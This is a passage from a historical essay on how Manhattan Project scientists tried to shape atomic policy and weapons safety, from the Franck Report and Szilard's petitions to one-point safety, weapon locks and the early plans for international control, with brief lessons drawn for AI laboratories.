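The committee predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level with the United States if the Americans kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee's forecast was far better than Groves's, which he gave to Congress as twenty years.

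But the Franck Report was partly right by luck. If Holloway's estimate is correct, the Soviet Union would have needed six or seven years to build an atomic bomb without spies, which the report did not mention. Whether the report was right about drawing even with the United States depends on the measure. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb after eight years and a true one after ten, but in 1961 it still had only a tenth as many intercontinental missiles as the United States.

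The Franck Report's advice to delay revealing the bomb if there was no hope of an international agreement looks better in hindsight than it probably did in 1945. Stalin sped up the Soviet program only after Hiroshima, so waiting might have slowed it, even though his spies had reported on the American program. A public demonstration would have proved to Stalin that the bomb worked, as an attack would, though less frighteningly, so it made sense only if it had a good chance of leading to an agreement. The officials and scientists who replied to the committee discussed the demonstration but hardly mentioned waiting.

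### From Chicago to the Interim Committee

The Franck Report reached the government after its advisers had already recommended using the bomb. In May Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members included Vannevar Bush, James Conant, the physicist Karl Compton and James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative and future Secretary of State. On May 31 the committee discussed the bomb with a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Robert Oppenheimer (the director of Los Alamos), Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton (Karl's brother and the director of the Chicago laboratory). On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It thought the best target would be a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses.

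Stimson had not asked the committee whether to use the bomb. Its secretary, Gordon Arneson, recalled in Johnson (1990), *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that Stimson considered this a matter for himself and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, to take to the President. The committee discussed it anyway. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Arneson said that the members considered a demonstration and quickly rejected it. They thought that an explosion on a deserted island would not be shocking enough, and Byrnes worried that a bomber might never reach a target in Japan if the United States announced the flight in advance. With hindsight, Arneson added that the test in New Mexico, which took place six weeks after the meeting, had left little to see except glassy sand.

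Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck left the report with one of Stimson's assistants. Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that the report did not mention "the probable net saving of many lives" if the bomb ended the war. He also objected that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

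Compton's first complaint was wrong, because Franck and colleagues had written that a loss of international trust might outweigh the saving of American lives, and that holding back might save more lives later. His second was a real disagreement, since the committee thought a demonstration would be warning enough and Compton did not. Accounts of the note's purpose differ. Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's influence, since he assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would deal with it in a few days. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes Compton as raising doubts but urging Stimson to study the report. Whatever his purpose, Compton directed the laboratory that produced the report, wrote the criticism that accompanied it and sat on the panel that responded to it.

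The panel answered in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), telling Stimson that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others favored military use to save American lives and thought it would also improve international relations. The panel was closer to the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems. Compton later reported that Lawrence had been reluctant to agree.

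On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation. Five days later George Harrison, Stimson's assistant and the committee's deputy chairman, sent Stimson a summary of the Franck Report's main arguments, which the committee had by then twice rejected. Historians do not know whether Stimson read the report itself.

The scientists had more success with their request to tell other countries about the bomb before using it. The panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, and Harrison noted that many scientists, including some who did not support the Franck Report, wanted to tell Stalin. The committee agreed that Truman should raise it with Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference. There Truman said only that the United States had a powerful new weapon, which was much less than the open discussion the scientists wanted.

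The public could not read the report until May 1946, and then only in a version from which the Manhattan Project's censors had removed political as well as technical passages. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered a sentence that the censors had typed over and inked out in an original copy. The committee wrote there that it feared an unannounced attack might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

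### Bard's dissent

Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, changed his mind. On June 27 he wrote a memorandum asking the government to give Japan a preliminary warning. He wanted the United States to keep its reputation as a great humanitarian nation. Arneson remembered Bard as the only member who favored a demonstration, but the memorandum called for a warning.

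Bard left his post on July 1. In some accounts he then went to the White House and told Truman that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary, and Truman replied that he had already considered the matter carefully. The meeting may never have happened, since according to the National Security Archive, Bard later denied it and the White House appointment logs do not show it. Bard's memorandum did reach Stimson, after Harrison forwarded it on June 28. It had no visible effect, even though Bard sat on the committee and faced none of the obstacles that Franck did.

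### The petitions and the poll

Szilard had been trying to reach the President since March. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to get Szilard an appointment, but Roosevelt died on April 12 with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then saw Byrnes, who thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in Eastern Europe, while Szilard feared it would start an arms race.

After the Franck Report failed, Szilard turned to a petition. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated July 3, he asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. He sent copies to Los Alamos and to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' crimes. The draft collected 59 signatures in Chicago, but he rewrote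 it to win more support instead of submitting it.

The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was dated July 17, the day after the first test. It no longer ruled out an attack, but asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others signed it, including the physicist Eugene Wigner and several senior staff, but also many research assistants and junior chemists. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed the petition.

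Oak Ridge scientists wrote their own petition, asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb, and give Japan time to consider the consequences, before using it without restriction. Howard Gest, a biologist who signed it, later examined the originals in the National Archives and reported in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that it had 67 signatures. Another petition, dated July 13, had 18. By his count, about 150 people signed one of the three petitions. Others wrote counter-petitions in favor of military use.

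Many more people might have signed the petition if they had been given the chance. Most workers did not know what they were making, and the military stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed. It never circulated at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, whom Szilard had asked to collect signatures there, said Oppenheimer persuaded him not to by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics. Teller later said he was ashamed of having agreed, though the historian Martin Sherwin thinks Teller may have shared Oppenheimer's view all along.

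The Chicago laboratory also polled 150 of its scientists in July, offering them five choices:

| How the United States should use the bomb | Share |
|---|---|
| In whatever way was militarily most effective at bringing prompt surrender with few American losses | 15% |
| In a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| In an experimental demonstration in the United States, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
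| In a public demonstration only, with no military use | 11% |
| Not at all in this war, keeping the bomb as secret as possible | 2% |

Both sides could claim a majority. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Oak Ridge district for Groves, added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gest instead adds the second and third rows, which gives 72 percent for some kind of demonstration followed by a chance to surrender.

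Both sums include the 46 percent who chose "a military demonstration in Japan", which the poll did not define. Some respondents may have pictured an explosion over an empty area and others an attack on a naval base. An official could even have argued that Hiroshima qualified, since Japan had a few days to surrender before the second bomb. Only 15 percent chose immediate use in the most effective way, the option closest to the government's plan, but only 13 percent wanted to rule out military use altogether. Most of the laboratory would have accepted an attack on a city if Japan had ignored a demonstration.

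### Did Truman see the petition?

Truman almost certainly did not see the petition before Hiroshima. Accounts differ on some of the dates, but the surviving documents show where the petition went.

Szilard wanted to send his petition directly to the White House, in a sealed envelope that only the President's staff could open. His colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. According to Gest, Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton on July 19, and Compton passed it to Nichols. On July 25 Nichols sent it to Groves with the other petitions and part of the poll.

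Nichols had no sympathy for Szilard, but he recommended forwarding the papers to the President "with the proper comments". He thought doing so would encourage scientists to keep to official channels, and he claimed that the papers as a whole supported the plans for using the bomb. Groves kept them for about a week. His office delivered them to Stimson's on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

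Some accounts, including the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), place Stimson in Europe on that date. Gest also places him there in one passage of his article, but writes in another that Stimson had returned from Potsdam on July 30. Stimson could therefore have seen the petition, which Harrison put in a secret file, but no document shows that he did.

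Arneson explained the decision in a memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reproduces. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled whether to use the bomb and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. He concluded that sending the papers to the White House would serve no useful purpose, particularly as the President was abroad.

The last reason was weak, because Stimson's staff could get papers to Truman when they thought them important. At about the same time, Arneson himself flew to Potsdam to deliver the statement that Truman would issue after the bombing, and reached the President's house as Truman's party was preparing to leave.

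Truman later told Clark Clifford, one of his advisers, that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. But Clifford wrote that nobody had given Truman a full argument for one.

Dissent was also risky for the scientists. On July 4, while Szilard was still collecting signatures, Groves was looking for evidence against him and wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask about a meeting Lindemann had had with Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Groves found nothing he could use. After the war, officials drew up lists of the signers that marked each one "Important" or "Not Important". Few of the signers continued in weapons work. Some could not get security clearances, and others did not want to continue.

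When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret. An officer told Szilard that readers might otherwise conclude that dissent had slowed the project. The petition remained secret until 1958.

### Why the advice failed

Military planners had discussed using the bomb against the Japanese fleet as early as May 1943, and officers were choosing target cities by the spring of 1945. The Interim Committee made its recommendation ten days before the Franck Report and more than six weeks before Szilard's petition. Historians disagree about how open the decision still was. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, while Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz think he made a real choice among several military and diplomatic options. If Bernstein is right, the scientists needed to challenge that assumption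 long before Truman took office, but if Sherwin and Alperovitz are right, they still had a chance in June, though they would have had to persuade Truman or Byrnes.

Every route from Chicago to the President passed through someone who could delay the scientists' advice or argue against it. The Scientific Panel was meant to give scientists a voice, but Arneson cited its existence as a reason to ignore the petitions. Rabinowitch recalled feeling that he was behind a "soundproof wall", because scientists could write to Washington or go there but never got a reaction.

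In October 1941 Roosevelt limited policy discussion to six people, which kept most scientists out of it for almost four years. By 1945 they were addressing officials who were used to deciding without them. But the government did listen to scientists it had chosen. Bush, Conant and Karl Compton sat on the Interim Committee, and the four members of the panel were among the most eminent physicists in the country.

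**Disagreement among scientists.** Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended using the bomb, so Franck could not say that the scientists who understood it best opposed its use. Supporters of using it also made a sincere argument for safety, though it led them to the opposite advice. Compton thought that using the bomb would teach the world what another war would mean, and the panel wrote that supporters of military use were more concerned with preventing war than with eliminating one weapon. This view cannot be properly tested, because no one knows how leaders would have behaved in later crises without the memory of Hiroshima.

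Almost as many people signed petitions at Oak Ridge as at Chicago, yet many histories call Chicago the only site that protested. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, suggests that archives are part of the reason. The University of Chicago holds the papers of Franck and many of his colleagues. An early historian of the scientists' movement annotated these papers, and archivists have since put more work into the collections that researchers use most.

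Better access to officials might not have been enough for the scientists to change the decision. Sherwin points out that the Franck committee and Truman's advisers both expected an attack on Japan to shock the Soviet Union. The committee considered this a danger, but Byrnes thought it would be useful. In May Stimson had written that the bomb gave the United States a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow. Officials were also already aware of moral objections. Marshall had warned on May 29 of the "opprobrium" that might follow from using such force without enough thought. Most of the decision-makers had therefore heard the main arguments, at least in outline, and gave more weight to ending the war quickly and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

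### Do only decision-makers shape decisions?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these failures that only the people who make a decision can reliably affect it, according to *Linkpost*, a review of their study (Langosco, 2022). They argue that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access are not enough. Szilard and Niels Bohr had all four, and Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in person to approach the Soviet Union, but both men failed.

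Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list because of its religious and cultural importance, and refused Groves's repeated requests to put it back. One official with the authority to decide did more to change where the bombs fell than about 150 people who signed petitions. Bard had a seat on the advisory committee, but that did not give him enough authority to change the decision.

Langosco, who has AI laboratories in mind, accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand their institution and have a concrete idea of how their advice will change what it does. Ramiro, a commenter on the review, replies that Szilard and Bohr may simply have attempted something very hard. Officials regarded them as experts on building the bomb, not on using it, and Szilard might have reached Roosevelt if the President had lived a little longer.

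Ramiro also gives examples of cases where scientists did influence policy, including the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Asilomar is a poor counterexample because the biologists there were themselves the decision-makers, mostly setting rules for their own experiments. The Montreal Protocol is a better one because scientists gave the warning but governments decided. Ramiro thinks such advice succeeded because it was closer to what governments already wanted, and Langosco agrees.

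Scientists without power could shape a decision when their advice served a goal that officials already had. Frisch and Peierls had no authority, but their 1940 memorandum led to the British report that helped persuade Roosevelt to expand the American program. They were offering a country at war a way to answer a German bomb, whereas Szilard and Franck in 1945 were asking a government to risk prolonging a war for the sake of a future agreement. This is bad news for safety-motivated researchers who expect to speed a project up now and restrain it later, because advice to restrain it is much harder to get accepted.

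Researchers can also pressure decision-makers by refusing to work. Neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition threatened this, and the threat would have been weak from Chicago, which had largely finished its part. Los Alamos still had bombs to assemble, so its scientists had more bargaining power, but they also had the least time to consider refusing. Richard Feynman, who worked there, later admitted that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

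## Safety work inside the weapons programs

In 1945 scientists asked the government to change its plans for the bomb, with almost no effect. Fixing a hazard requires much less of officials, who also want to avoid accidents, so a careful insider should have had the best chance of making a difference on weapons safety.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer led a group studying whether a fission explosion could set off a fusion bomb. Edward Teller noticed that the explosion's heat might also fuse nuclei in the surrounding air or water. If each burning patch released enough energy to ignite the next, a single test could destroy all life. Oppenheimer went to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton. Ord recounts that Compton thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance. Compton minded a German victory less than a disaster, so his enmity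 in the race model was below 1.

Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, said in a 1982 interview that he had not believed "from the first minute" that a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. He would not have bothered with Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan, he said in the interview, which is quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and further work soon convinced the group, including Teller, that the fire could not spread.

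Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. The reaction they feared most was between two nitrogen nuclei. Positively charged nuclei repel each other, but in very hot air they can collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. Hot air also loses energy, because its electrons radiate as they swerve past nuclei, and most of this radiation escapes through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

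The three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched and that all the energy would stay where the reaction released it. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding fission bomb, the losses were less than three times the gains. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to such a temperature. In so large a volume, the radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

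"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a Los Alamos report from August 1946, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a fusion reaction to spread through the air, but called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. Later work supports the report's conclusion. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, and twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

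Nobody outside the program could check the wartime calculation, because the program's existence was secret. The 1946 report stayed classified until 1973. Ord points out that the scientists also had a motive to find the bomb safe, and suggests that the project could have had a second team repeat the analysis and a "red team" argue against going ahead. Both teams could have worked in secret. If Teller had been right that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, secrecy would have been much more dangerous, because a German test could have ignited it too and the Allies would have had to warn the enemy.

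American political leaders seem to have had no say in the decision to accept the risk that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Daniel Ellsberg found no sign that anyone told Roosevelt or Truman about it. Hitler did hear of a similar risk. According to Albert Speer, Heisenberg would not say for certain that a fission reaction could be kept under control, and Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

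A 1959 magazine article reported that Compton had been willing to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was below about three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this number, since the 1946 report contains nothing from which to derive it. If Compton did use such a threshold, it was not obviously strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

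### Castle Bravo

Ord doubts that the scientists managed this risk well enough, because weapons scientists later made a large error in a similar calculation. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Published accounts give a forecast yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, most often 5 or 6, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The usual explanation is that the designers assumed the lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel would contribute nothing. Neutrons turn the other isotope, lithium-6, into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Ord repeats this account, as does *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which he wrote with two colleagues. But Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). The laboratory did know little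 about lithium-7 at the time, and raised its estimate of how readily the isotope makes tritium more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Bates and Chadwick recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error in the data on how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be known.

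This correction doesn't weaken Ord's warning. Leading experts underestimated Bravo's yield by a factor of two or three, and seventy years later their successors still can't explain why. An error that large would have eliminated the smallest safety margin in the 1946 report. But Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit and erred on the side of overstating the danger at each step. Bravo is therefore a good reason to have a second team check such work, but weak evidence that the atmosphere was ever at risk.

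William Ogle, who led the task force's scientific group at Bravo, allowed for an error in the predicted yield. He planned the distances for aircraft around his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. The task force also asked Los Alamos for the largest yield it should allow for, and eleven days before the test the laboratory answered 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, think Ogle's caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

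Ogle had prepared for a bigger explosion than predicted, but about 665 people living on nearby atolls still received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached them even at the expected yield, because the forecasters had underestimated how much would fall from the top of the cloud.

People outside the weapons programs forced the next change. The Castle Bravo test became public knowledge two weeks later, when a Japanese fishing boat that had been 14 miles outside the official danger area reached port with a sick crew. The US Navy's Pacific command then enlarged the danger area from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The outcry over the fallout also helped bring about the 1963 test ban.

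### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the war, workers at the Oak Ridge plants enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. According to Richard Feynman's 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were harmless. But a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons. The reaction could kill people nearby with radiation, though it would not explode like a bomb. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw how workers were handling the solutions and raised the alarm.

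Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with calculations of safe amounts of uranium. The Army was reluctant to let him explain the physics to people who were not supposed to know it. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he was allowed to explain it. By his account, the officer in charge thought about it for five minutes and agreed, and engineers then redesigned parts of the plant. Feynman told the story thirty years later with himself as the hero, but the danger was real. In 1958, uranium solution at Oak Ridge collected in a drum with water and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived.

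Feynman's request had advantages that the Franck Report lacked. The Army needed Los Alamos to vouch for the plant, and granting the request meant giving up only some secrecy, with no outsiders involved. Los Alamos was slower to correct its own unsafe practices. Its physicists kept bringing pieces of bomb material together by hand, and accidents with the same plutonium core killed Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946. The laboratory switched to remote control only after Slotin's death.

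### One-point safety

An implosion bomb works only if its explosive goes off at many points at almost the same instant. A fire, a bullet or a plane crash would probably set it off at one point, squeezing the core unevenly. A weapon is "one-point safe" if a detonation that starts at one point cannot cause a significant nuclear explosion.

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki took off with its plutonium core already inside. Designs from about 1949 let crews keep the core separate and insert it during the flight, so a crash on takeoff could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the armed services began to receive weapons with the core sealed inside, which were quicker to use. From 1955 the weapons laboratories tested designs in Nevada by setting off the explosive at one point. Some designs failed, and one test in December 1957 released the energy of about 500 tons of TNT. In 1968 the government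 required that, if the explosive goes off at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million.

The best evidence that this work mattered comes from two crashes of American bombers, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosive in six hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but none produced a nuclear explosion.

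Safety devices could make a weapon less reliable. Designers at Livermore could not make the first warhead for Polaris submarines one-point safe by shape alone, so they filled its hollow core with a neutron-absorbing wire that a motor would pull out before use. In the 1960s inspectors found that the wire could become brittle and break, which would have turned many of the warheads into duds. Military officers often resisted safety devices because they feared such failures.

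### Locks on the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with several allied forces in Europe. American law required that the weapons stay in American custody, but members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases late that year and found that this custody was often minimal. In a secret session, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled "just a token custody" and the fear that saboteurs or rebellious officers might seize a weapon (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). One base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

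Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock that only Americans could release. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission was on the tour, and the laboratories began work almost at once. The committee's recommendations reached President Kennedy in February 1961. In June 1962 he issued an order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), that covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those with American forces.

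The idea became an order in about eighteen months, but installation took longer. That September General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that American troops could be "disarmed in effect" if a hurried device failed or communications broke down. Holifield's committee, which had asked for the locks, agreed that weapons wholly in American hands did not need them. In March 1963 the program received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Five months later the government was still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding on locks for its Minuteman missiles.

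### Would someone else have done it?

Most of the people in these cases were not safety-motivated researchers. Teller found the ignition problem while trying to design a hydrogen bomb, and Agnew spent his career building weapons. In all these cases, other people could probably have done the technical work. Several physicists could have done the ignition calculation, and Segrè noticed the danger at Oak Ridge before Feynman went there. Whole laboratories worked on one-point safety, and their sponsors had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear explosion on an American airfield.

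Other scientists were less likely to have pressed these safety concerns. Oppenheimer told Compton about the ignition problem, which Bethe would not have done. Another scientist might have accepted the Army's first answer at Oak Ridge. Agnew's idea for a lock on the weapons required both a committee with legal power over them and someone who knew that a lock was feasible.

Bob Peurifoy was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical parts. From the mid-1970s he urged the government to refit or retire older weapons that a fire or a stray current might set off. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how the armed services put this off for years. The government took some of the weapons off its alert bombers only in 1990, after press reports and while a panel of physicists was studying the problem for Congress. The fifteen-year delay suggests that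 a known hazard can last a long time even when someone inside the program is pressing to fix it, which seems to count against the view that anyone would have done Peurifoy's work.

### Did safer weapons lead to more weapons?

Safety work can also make a dangerous practice acceptable, an objection that is strongest for one-point safety. The Air Force could hardly have kept bombers carrying sealed hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock if a crash might have caused a nuclear explosion. The bombers that crashed at Palomares and Thule were both on such flights, so the work that prevented a nuclear explosion there had also helped make the flights acceptable. The Air Force ended them after Thule.

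The locks are a weaker example. Kennedy's order covered weapons still to be sent to Europe as well as those already there, and the American stockpile in Europe grew to about 7,000 weapons during the 1960s. Without locks, Congress might have insisted on bringing some weapons home. But the buildup had started before Agnew suggested them, and Holifield's complaint was about weapons that allied forces already had. Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements reduce risk when they apply to something that everyone was going to deploy anyway. Most of the weapons fitted with locks would probably have been deployed without them.

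## From Bohr's proposal to the test ban: scientists and the rules for nuclear weapons

Safer weapons and better locks did not limit how many bombs governments could build. Limiting the weapons themselves required rival governments to agree, which is much harder than getting one government to prevent its own accidents. Many of the scientists who pressed for limits had helped build the first bombs, so if working on a dangerous technology gives people influence over such rules, the effect should be visible here.

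### Bohr's case for telling Stalin early

Niels Bohr stayed in occupied Copenhagen until September 1943, when he fled to avoid arrest. Earlier that year he had declined an invitation to Britain because he did not think anyone could build an atomic bomb during the war. In London he learned how far the Allied bomb project had come and joined the British group. Oppenheimer recalled in lectures published by The New York Review of Books that Bohr took a lively interest in the technical work at Los Alamos. In Oppenheimer's view, Bohr mattered more because he made the project "seem hopeful" to scientists who had misgivings. Bohr may therefore have helped the work along while worrying about where it would lead.

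Bohr expected the wartime alliance to break down and an arms race to follow. In a July 1944 memorandum, quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to begin talks on control while the three countries were still allies. In March 1945 he argued that if they waited until their own preparations were far advanced, the offer would look like coercion. He also thought early talks would show whether each side was sincere, since each would have to say what it was prepared to give up.

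Bohr's plan would have required a great deal of Stalin. Bohr thought every major technical enterprise, including military ones, would have to be open to international control, and he knew how secretive the Soviet state was. He hoped a generous early offer might change its whole outlook.

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt in early 1944 and reported that the President was impressed. The historian Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, calls Bohr's meeting with Churchill on May 16 a disaster. Churchill was busy preparing for the Normandy landings and spent much of the meeting talking to his adviser Frederick Lindemann about other things. A British colleague had feared that Bohr would fail because of his "inarticulate whisper". Roosevelt was much warmer when he met Bohr on August 26, and promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

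The two leaders met that September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr was not leaking information, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Lindemann that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

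Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private approach to Stalin, not a public announcement. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) shows that Bush also misunderstood Bohr. He believed Bohr favored using the bomb as a threat against Germany and having Britain and America control it after the war, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush and Lindemann both assured Roosevelt that Bohr was trustworthy, but Bohr never regained his access to the President.

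Bohr's work on the project had given him secret knowledge of the bomb and, together with his fame, had got him meetings with Roosevelt and Churchill. It also exposed him to suspicion. He had reached Roosevelt by talking to Frankfurter, who had no clearance, and that conversation counted against Bohr. So did a friendly letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa inviting him to Moscow, even though British intelligence had helped Bohr write his refusal.

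Telling Stalin about the bomb would have revealed less than Churchill feared, because Soviet spies had been reporting on it since 1941. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, in which case telling him might also have achieved less than Bohr hoped.

### Civilian control

The atomic scientists had more success with American law. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which many scientists thought would keep nuclear research under military control. Under the bill, people who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The scientists with the best access to government mostly supported it. Bush and Conant testified in its favor, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence considered it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

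Less famous scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge fought it. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn, where they gave interviews, lobbied Congress and gained influence out of proportion to their numbers, according to a historian quoted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported at the time that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Their local groups joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had about 3,000 members at its height.

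Truman withdrew his support for the bill. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December, with the scientists' help, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. The law transferred the Army's nuclear work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists did not get everything they wanted. General Groves persuaded a senator to add a committee through which the military could advise the commission, and Congress added harsh penalties for revealing secrets, according to The President and the Bomb, a reference site on nuclear authority.

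This victory came more from public pressure than from private access. The scientists' wartime work still helped, because it made them famous and gave them expertise that Congress lacked. They also had an easier task than Franck had in 1945. Many members of Congress already disliked military control in peacetime. A bill can also be stopped at many points in Congress, whereas Truman and a few advisers could decide alone to bomb Hiroshima.

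Civilian control did not slow the buildup. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Truman left nearly all the weapons with the commission, but from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military took custody of almost all of them. The campaign also had a drawback. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control.

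### How international control was meant to work

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control, which would place dangerous nuclear materials and plants under an international body. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist among them, taught the others how a bomb worked and wrote much of the plan.

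In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by rejecting a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. Making fuel for a power plant and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended. One enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and an agency that did no research of its own would not recognize a new kind of plant.

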